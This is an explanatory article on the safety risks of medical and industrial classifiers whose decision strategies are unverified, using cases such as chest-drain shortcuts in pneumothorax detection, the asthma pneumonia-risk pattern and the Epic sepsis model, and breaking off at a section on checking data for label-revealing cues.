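# Safety risks of medical and safety-critical classifiers whose decision strategies have not been verified

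## What an unverified decision strategy is

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as an X-ray, to a category or gives it a score for one. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out scans that may show an urgent condition, and factories use them to reject faulty parts. A classifier learns from examples how to tell pneumonia from a healthy lung, and the rule it learns may differ from the one the developers had in mind. Its decision strategy consists of the features it relies on and the way it combines them to reach its output. The strategy is unverified if nobody has established what those features are and whether relying on them is sound where the classifier will be used. Many classifiers with unverified strategies may well rely on the right features, but a good test score is weak evidence of that because of how developers train and test them.

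The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Since the update of 4 September 2026, the list has had 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest field, for 154, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of the growth is recent, with 42 authorisations listed for the two decades to 2015 and 335 for 2025 alone. The FDA also adds older decisions late, which is probably one reason why earlier counts are lower, such as the 1,357 devices that Lunde (2026) found up to 5 December 2025.

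These figures are only a rough guide to the number of classifiers. The FDA finds its entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and product codes, and it does not claim the list is complete. MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, points out that the FDA's definition of a device covers hardware as well as software. An entry is therefore not necessarily a stand-alone classifier.

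### Training, testing and the usual measures

A developer starts with labelled examples, such as X-rays that radiologists have marked as showing a condition or not, and splits them at random into a training set and a held-out test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters (θ), to make the average of ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) over the training examples as small as possible. Here x is the input, y is its label, f<sub>θ</sub>(x) is the model's output, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. This average does not depend on which part of the image produced the output, so any feature that tends to accompany the label can help reduce it.

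The developer then runs the finished model on held-out examples, which were not used in training, and counts its correct and incorrect results. In an invented example, the test set has 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show the condition. The classifier gives each image a high, middle or low score, and the clinic flags images with high or middle scores.

| Score | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
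| High (flagged) | 70 | 18 |
| Middle (flagged) | 20 | 72 |
| Low (not flagged) | 10 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 out of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that show the condition, here 90 out of 180, or 50%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 people in 1,000 had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%.

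AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance. Pairing each of the 100 cases with each of the 900 non-cases gives 90,000 pairs. The case has the higher score in 77,940 of them, and the two tie in 10,800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 83,340 divided by 90,000, or about 0.93. Unlike the other measures, AUC does not depend on the clinic's cutoff for flagging.

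All of these numbers come from comparing outputs with labels. Suppose that each of the 180 flagged images has a small text marker in one corner, printed by the portable machine the hospital uses for its sickest patients, and that none of the other 820 has one. A classifier that flags images with the marker would produce these counts, and so would one that examines the lungs, misses ten faint cases and raises some false alarms. In a hospital whose machines print no marker, the first classifier would flag nobody.

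### The horse photographs

The best-known real case of this kind involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes a statistical summary of small image patches and applies a linear rule to it. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

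The researchers then used an explanation method, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Their method works backwards from the output score and divides it among the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each photograph. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's were brightest in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. The researchers then checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them in the almost ten years that the benchmark had been in use.

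A heatmap only suggests that a model relies on a feature, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision considerably, and in one example the model no longer recognised the horse. The same edit hardly changed the network's output. The Fisher vector model correctly did not classify a picture of a sports car on a green meadow as a horse, but it did after they pasted the tag into the corner.

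Only a fifth of the pictures had the tag, so it cannot explain a score of 80% by itself. Many of the other horse photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the model relied on hurdles and other surroundings. The researchers grouped the heatmaps automatically, using a procedure they named spectral relevance analysis, and found that the model had four strategies for horse pictures, only one of which centred on the horse and rider. The neural network also used a flawed strategy, recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding that the software added at the borders to make each image square, because that padding was usually plain blue around an aeroplane.

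Lapuschkin and colleagues named this behaviour after another horse, Clever Hans, who appeared to solve arithmetic problems before audiences in early twentieth-century Germany. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to slight, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). The Clever Hans effect means being right for the wrong reason. The more common technical term is shortcut, meaning a decision strategy that works on the training and test data but relies on a cue, such as the source tag, that is not evidence of the condition itself.

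### Why a held-out test misses shortcuts

In a toy experiment described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by position.

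The test on similar pictures could not have exposed this, because all three rules give the right answers there. A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, including any accidents of collection that tie a cue to the label. Developers want this resemblance because it makes the test a fair estimate of performance on further data from the same source, but it also makes the cue as useful in the test as it was in training. If a text marker agrees with the label in 95% of one hospital's images, a classifier that reads only the marker will score about 95% on held-out images from that hospital. A larger test set would only estimate that 95% more precisely. Collecting more training data in the same way does not reliably help either, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that very large datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities.

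*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and language instructions, keeps this account and makes parts of it more exact. It gives the precondition for a shortcut as I<sub>train</sub>(T; Z) > 0, where T is the task, Z is an irrelevant visual cue and I is their mutual information, which is zero only if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For a classifier, the label takes the place of the task. An ordinary test keeps the pairings of T and Z found in training. A test that can reveal the shortcut changes those pairings so that the cue points to one task and the instruction to another.

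A model may rely on the cue even when the same image contains better evidence, because the cue is often easier to learn. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that matches the intended rule on every input in the training domain and has a shorter description. A learning method that favours simple rules will therefore tend to learn the shortcut. The definition is an idealisation, since real cues seldom match the label perfectly, but it fits the horse pictures quite well because a tag that looks much the same each time is a simpler pattern than an animal in changing poses.

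### Overfitting, distribution shift and useful correlations

Ordinary overfitting is easy to confuse with a shortcut. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of individual training examples, so it does well on those and badly on held-out ones, and the developer can see the gap between the two scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the Fisher vector model had "overfitted" the benchmark (the quotation marks are theirs), but the tag also worked on held-out photographs, which makes it a shortcut under the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues.

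Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was developed on and the data it is used on. It can hurt a classifier even if its strategy is sound. If a hospital buys a noisier scanner, a model that relies on lung tissue may lose accuracy because the tissue is harder to make out. A shortcut, by contrast, is in the model from the start, and it can already cause errors at the original hospital for patients whose images lack the cue. Those errors lower average accuracy noticeably if a shift breaks the link between cue and label. An investigator cannot tell from a drop in accuracy at a new site alone which of the two problems caused it.

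The hardest distinction to make is between a shortcut and a legitimately useful correlation. The Fisher vector model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. But boats are usually on water, so the rule might be good enough for sorting holiday pictures. A patient's age changes the odds of many diseases, so a good doctor takes it into account even though it is not a sign of disease on a scan. Geirhos and colleagues conceded that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

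They also described a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The hospital's rate is real information, but it isn't evidence about the individual patient's lungs, and it stops being useful at a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Relying on it is therefore a shortcut in a device sold to read chest X-rays. A chest drain on an X-ray is a clearer example, since doctors insert one after they have found the problem that the classifier is supposed to find.

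Whether a human expert would use a feature is a poor test of whether a classifier should. In medicine the aim may be to do better than people, and a classifier can pick up signs that doctors do not know about. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite a classifier that predicts where cells cut and join gene sequences, and explanations of its predictions can point researchers to the sequence patterns that matter. Reviewers have to settle whether the feature is evidence of the condition for the task as stated, and whether the connection will last. Answering these questions requires knowledge of the disease and of how people collected the data, which the test score does not provide.

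### What verification would have to show

Verifying a decision strategy means showing which cues the output depends on and that this dependence holds in the intended use. Lapuschkin and colleagues did the first part on a small scale with the edited photographs, where they changed only the tag and observed the output. The second part concerns particular patients, equipment and tasks. Evidence that a classifier relies on lung texture in images from one make of scanner does not show what it relies on when another make renders the texture differently.

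Good average performance establishes neither part. In principle, an investigator could work out a strategy from behaviour alone by recording the output for every possible variation of the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that there are too many variations to do this in practice, and that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative.

A classifier's decision strategy matters even when its test results are good. If the test cases are drawn fairly from a fixed setting, average performance indicates roughly how many errors to expect there, but not which patients they will affect. In the invented table, a sensitivity of 90% is compatible with missing every patient whose image has no marker. The average also doesn't indicate how long performance will hold up once the hospital replaces its machines or sends a different group of patients for scanning.

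A classifier's decision strategy can be verified to different degrees. A deep network can combine its inputs in more ways than anyone could list, so nobody can expect a complete account of how it decides. But for many classifiers, it is possible to show that the output changes when the evidence of disease changes, and stays the same when someone adds or removes the cues that people who know the data have reason to suspect.

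## Tracing a shortcut to the harm it can cause

A classifier can rely on a shortcut without hurting anyone. The Fisher vector model recognised horses by a source tag, but nobody's safety depended on it. How much a shortcut matters depends on where people use the classifier and what they do with its output. Four questions lead from the shortcut to the possible harm:

1. Which cue does the classifier rely on?
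2. When will that cue be absent or misleading in use?
3. Which error follows, and for which cases?
4. Who acts on that error, and with what result?

Engineers can often identify the cue from the model and its training data. They usually need someone who knows the ward or the production line to tell them when the cue will be missing, and only the people who receive the output can say what a wrong output would lead them to do. The sequence of events leading to harm can also be interrupted at any step. For example, a missing flag may do almost no harm if a radiologist reads every X-ray within minutes anyway.

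*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a similar path for medical AI in general, from a weakness in the data or design, through the model's behaviour and users' responses, to a change in care and finally to harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin warn against treating every technical failure as an injury and against assuming that correct outputs are safe. A correct recommendation can do damage if, for example, it produces more referrals than a clinic can handle. The four questions are narrower because they start from a known or suspected cue.

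### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined how these drains affected a classifier trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Another researcher had built the classifier, a neural network, to reproduce a well-known published result. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain.

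The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored those with and without drains separately. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published result, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The overall AUC looked good largely because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

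The suspected cue here is the drain, which is absent when doctors have not yet treated the patient and a warning would be most useful. A classifier that relies on it could miss a pneumothorax in the patients who are in danger, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one is usually benign. The consequences depend on how the classifier is used. If a hospital uses it to move urgent X-rays to the top of the radiologists' queue, an untreated patient's image might stay where it was while images of patients who already had drains moved ahead of it.

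The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the classifier relies on the drain. Collapsed lungs without a drain may be harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains. They also found a hidden subset, a group of cases within one label on which performance differs from the average, in a task with no obvious cue like the drain. A hip fracture classifier had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but only 90.0% for subtle fractures.

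In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with classifiers trained on a different collection, CheXpert. Each test set had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of positive images with drains varied. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the positive images had drains and 0.77 when none did. On images from CXR14, the same classifiers had AUCs of 0.81 and about 0.66.

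The repeat makes it unlikely that the gap is peculiar to one dataset or network, but cases without drains could still be harder to classify in both collections. Settling this would require changing only the drain and observing the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. The answer makes little difference to patients, because the classifier does worse on untreated cases either way, but it matters more to whoever has to repair the classifier.

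A calculation with invented numbers shows how the mix of cases can hide the problem. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.60 for those without. If p is the share of cases with a drain, overall sensitivity is 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p). The table shows the results for 1,000 pneumothoraces in each of two settings.

| | 80% have drains | 20% have drains |
|---|---|---|
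| Cases with a drain | 800 | 200 |
| Missed cases with a drain | 40 | 10 |
| Cases without a drain | 200 | 800 |
| Missed cases without a drain | 80 | 320 |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Its overall sensitivity falls from 0.88 to 0.67 only because fewer of the patients have drains, as might happen if a hospital moved it from the wards to the emergency department. It misses 40% of untreated patients in both settings, so the move would not have broken it, though staff there might think it had. Even in the first setting, untreated patients make up a fifth of the cases but two-thirds of the misses.

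A large gap in performance does not always mean serious harm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts bone and joint X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, a wider gap than the one for drains. They thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding and rarely leads to rapid complications.

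### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

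Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Unlike the chest drain, the patient's asthma is still in the medical record when the model is used, but it becomes misleading once doctors use the model to decide who gets the care that made asthma look protective. The model then gives a risk score that is too low, and a doctor who follows it sends home a patient who needs hospital care.

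This error raises a model's score on an ordinary held-out test, because the asthma patients in the test set received intensive care too. It would probably also raise the score in external validation (testing on data from institutions that supplied no development data) if the other hospitals treated asthma patients the same way. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argued that whether a model is correct depends on what people use it for. A health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care can use the pneumonia model as it is, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs a repaired one.

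The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have dealt with the asthma problem by removing that feature or retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they were worried about similar patterns that they could not see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

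Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model learned the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that such patients get earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing or editing those parts of the model.

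The neural networks could not have hurt anyone, because the project kept them away from patients. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because the rule-based system had, but no one showed this directly. The inference is plausible, since logistic regression had learned the rule too. The case is good evidence that a dangerous pattern can improve a model's score, but not of how often such patterns reach patients.

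### Sepsis alerts and what clinicians already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment improves survival, so many hospitals run software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health record software company Epic Systems. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression model. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News that it used 50 variables, including lab results, vital signs and medication orders (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

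Antibiotics were among the inputs, and a doctor who orders them may well suspect sepsis already. The model may therefore be using clinicians' own suspicion, reflected in their orders, as a cue. This cue is absent in patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, for whom an early warning would be most useful.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the hospitalisations. It reported an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These results show that the model performed poorly, but they don't identify the cause.

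In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by changing which scores they counted. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at two o'clock and antibiotics at three, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at six. The usual evaluation counts a high score at five o'clock as a successful early prediction, although treatment has already begun. The researchers therefore also ran an evaluation that counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). Their data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

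| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The problem affected 85% of the sepsis cases, in which the first of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers counted only scores from before the blood culture. It hardly changed when they used the fluid order as the cutoff.

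Only part of the fall reflects reliance on clinicians' orders. Earlier scores also draw on less information, because patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. This suggests that reliance on orders accounts for less than half of the Epic model's loss. The estimate is rough because the models differed in other ways and the data came from a single medical centre.

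The model's errors are easier to establish than their cause. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model failed to flag four out of five sepsis patients before treatment began, and most of its early alerts were for patients who never developed sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, where the sensitivity was 14.7% and the median warning time was zero minutes.

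Doctors and nurses act on these alerts, or learn to ignore them. A late alert adds nothing if treatment has already started, and a false one takes time from other patients and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Most seriously, staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Kamran and colleagues warned that patients without an alert might not get timely monitoring and treatment if clinicians followed the model. But their study used past records and did not measure whether this happened.

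There is also evidence that the alerts can help. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department comparing standard care with standard care plus the Epic alert and a notification to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after an average of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others, according to Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial had only 598 patients and did not test the alert separately from the pharmacist's involvement. Still, an alert that largely repeats a doctor's suspicion might speed up treatment by bringing in a second person. Epic made a similar argument in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, pointing to published benefits in hospitals with different workflows.

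### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees, adopted the more widely accepted Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

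*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture were counted. This is a large improvement on the first version, whose AUC in the same hospitals was 0.65 to 0.84 even without that restriction.

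The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The test also excluded many patients, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet. At Michigan, this left out 30% of encounters with sepsis.

Results from another health system are less reassuring. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version in a silent trial at Mass General Brigham in 2024, using live patients but hiding the scores from clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. It did not fall when they stopped the analysis at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it dropped to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.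 The model's inputs still included medication administration and procedures, so it may rely partly on clinicians' actions. However, stopping at the lactate order also raised a summary measure of precision from 0.24 to 0.38. This restriction probably changed the mix of patients too, which makes the drop in AUC hard to interpret.

The definition of a sepsis case limits both studies. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody recognises and treats a patient's sepsis, the evaluation counts the patient as not having it and any alert as a false alarm. Using only predictions made before the first order doesn't solve this, because every recorded case is still one that clinicians eventually noticed. The studies therefore cannot show how well the model finds patients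 whom doctors would otherwise miss.

The recorded time of onset is also late by clinicians' standards. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model trained to predict that onset time can therefore seem early even when its warning comes after an attentive doctor would have started treatment.

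The findings about the first version are still relevant because more than 100 health care organisations were still using it as of August 2025, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version.

### A change of image software in factory inspection

Factories often use anomaly detectors to find faulty products. Such a detector learns from images of good items and scores each new image by how much it differs from them. A cutoff on that score turns the detector into a classifier. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple detector that compares each image, pixel by pixel, with its closest matches among the good items. They used MVTec-AD, a public collection of product photographs, and kept five categories on which the detector did well: bottles,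 capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

The researchers used an explanation method to find out what the scores depended on. Most of each score came from pixels that showed the defect, but a significant part came from irrelevant background, especially its very fine detail. This detail is the cue, and it can disappear if a factory changes its camera or image software.

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated a change of this kind by replacing the program that shrinks the photographs before inspection. The original program kept some pixels and dropped the rest, which leaves jagged detail. The new one smoothed the image as it shrank it, which gives a better picture by ordinary standards. But the share of defective items that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

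Smoothing removed fine detail that had been raising the scores. The scores fell but the cutoff stayed the same, so many defective items scored below it and passed. Missing defects is a particular concern because a factory may have no one checking the items that pass. The factory then wastes more work on defective items at the next stage of production and may face an expensive recall. A manager who sees fewer rejects might conclude that quality has improved. The risk of injury depends on the product, and is greater for a faulty pill than for a faulty toothbrush.

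This experiment used benchmark photographs, and a real factory might notice the change or reset the cutoff after updating its software. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated design with several safeguards against irrelevant variation, and its performance dropped noticeably too, so the weakness isn't limited to very simple detectors. Vehicle incidents raise similar questions but need separate treatment because a vehicle acts on its classifier's output within moments.

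### Documented harm

The evidence for a path to harm is stronger in some of these cases than in others, but none of the studies traced a shortcut to an injured person. Most used stored images or past records. The trial at MetroHealth, which provides the strongest evidence on patient outcomes, found a benefit.

Reports of actual injuries come mainly from the FDA's database of adverse events. Manufacturers must report to it, and health professionals may. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and counted 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These 489 adverse events involved only 36 of the devices. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a separate analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, in which 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses.

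People have been harmed in events involving AI-enabled devices, but the reports rarely show whether the AI was responsible. Many of these devices are physical machines that contain some AI, so an injury might come from the hardware, the data connection or how someone used the device. The reports also omit how often hospitals used the devices, so 30 injuries could mean a very low injury rate or a great deal of under-reporting.

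Recalls have the same limitation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 12.1% for combinations of software and hardware and 2.1% for stand-alone software. They sorted the reported problems into standard categories. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reports of usage problems, 11 of software problems and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. A shortcut could have caused the problems in any of these categories, but no category shows whether one did.

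Devices without a clinical performance study had a recall rate of 7.8%, compared with 2.6% for devices with one. This is weak evidence that unverified classifiers fail more often, since there were only 43 recalls and devices without studies may differ in other ways. A clinical study can also miss a shortcut. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked at the 13 recalled devices with a reported clinical study, and found separate results by sex for one device and by age for two. An overall result could easily hide a gap like the one between patients with and without drains.

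A shortcut error is also unlikely to be clearly recorded in a reporting system. A classifier that fails to flag a collapsed lung shows no visible fault, unlike a device that overheats, and a doctor who finds the collapse later may treat it as an ordinary miss. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the FDA's database, which covers all medical devices, captures the kinds of problems specific to AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, has an entry on the Epic model, with press coverage such as *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). But the entry's title refers to high error rates on seriously ill patients, not to a particular injury.

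The number of wrong outputs doesn't show how many patients were harmed, because people correct some errors and others don't affect the outcome. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. The same caution applies to estimating injuries from a chest X-ray classifier's error rate, though it is a different kind of system.

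To attribute an injury to a shortcut, an investigator would need to rerun the exact version of the software on the patient's original input, with the cue added or removed, and find out what the clinician would have done with a correct output. A problem code in a database does not provide the information needed for either step. The available reports therefore cannot show how many injuries shortcuts have caused, and the lack of a confirmed number is not evidence that the number is small.

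## Checking the data for cues that give away the label

A classifier can only learn a shortcut if the cue is in its training data, so developers can look for likely cues before training. Four checks are useful, starting with the easiest. Developers can list where each image and its label came from, try to predict the label from that list alone, try to predict the hospital or scanner from the image, and train a model on images with the relevant anatomy masked. The studies that used these checks did not set pass marks, so developers have to judge when to stop. A reasonable rule is to stop when a high test score would no longer be good evidence that the classifier detects the condition.

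### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues described, which had learned to identify the hospital, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study that illustrates most of these checks. Its dataset contained 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (the CXR14 collection), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were labelled positive, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

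The researchers trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both. They kept Indiana's images for external validation. The table shows the AUC on images not used in training.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
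| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 at Indiana. With the cutoff set to catch at least 95% of cases, its specificity was 71% in the pooled test and 23% at Indiana. Anyone who relied on the pooled result would have expected far fewer false alarms than the classifier produced at Indiana.

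The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.745 to 0.885, is entirely below 0.931. The classifier trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, so combining the data did not obviously make it worse. The problem was the pooled test, which greatly overstated how well the classifier recognised pneumonia. One sign of this in the table is that the classifier's AUC was lower at each of the two hospitals separately than on their pooled images.

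### Where the images and labels came from

For each image, the list should include the hospital, department, scanner, scan date, reason for the scan, any software that processed the file, and how the image was labelled. Image files and clinical notes contain much of this information. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used those sources to compile 14 facts about the hospital's workflow, including the priority of the order, the technician and the waiting time.

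In the pneumonia data, such a list would have shown that the three hospital systems had very different patients. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. At Indiana, people assigned the labels after reading the radiologists' reports, while software labelled the images from the other two systems. At Mount Sinai, the software marked an image as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore reflect labelling rather than disease.

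Differences within a single hospital are easier to miss. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text. A network could tell which department an image came from with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they went back and looked at the images. Developers should therefore check sample images from every source as well as the metadata.

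Developers should stop at this point if nearly all the positive images come from one source and nearly all the negative ones from another, as happened with some COVID-19 X-ray models. No later analysis of the same data can separate the disease from the source. They should also stop if they cannot find out where the images came from. This problem is common. Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public collections of medical images leave out acquisition details and workflow data.

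### Predicting the label from metadata alone

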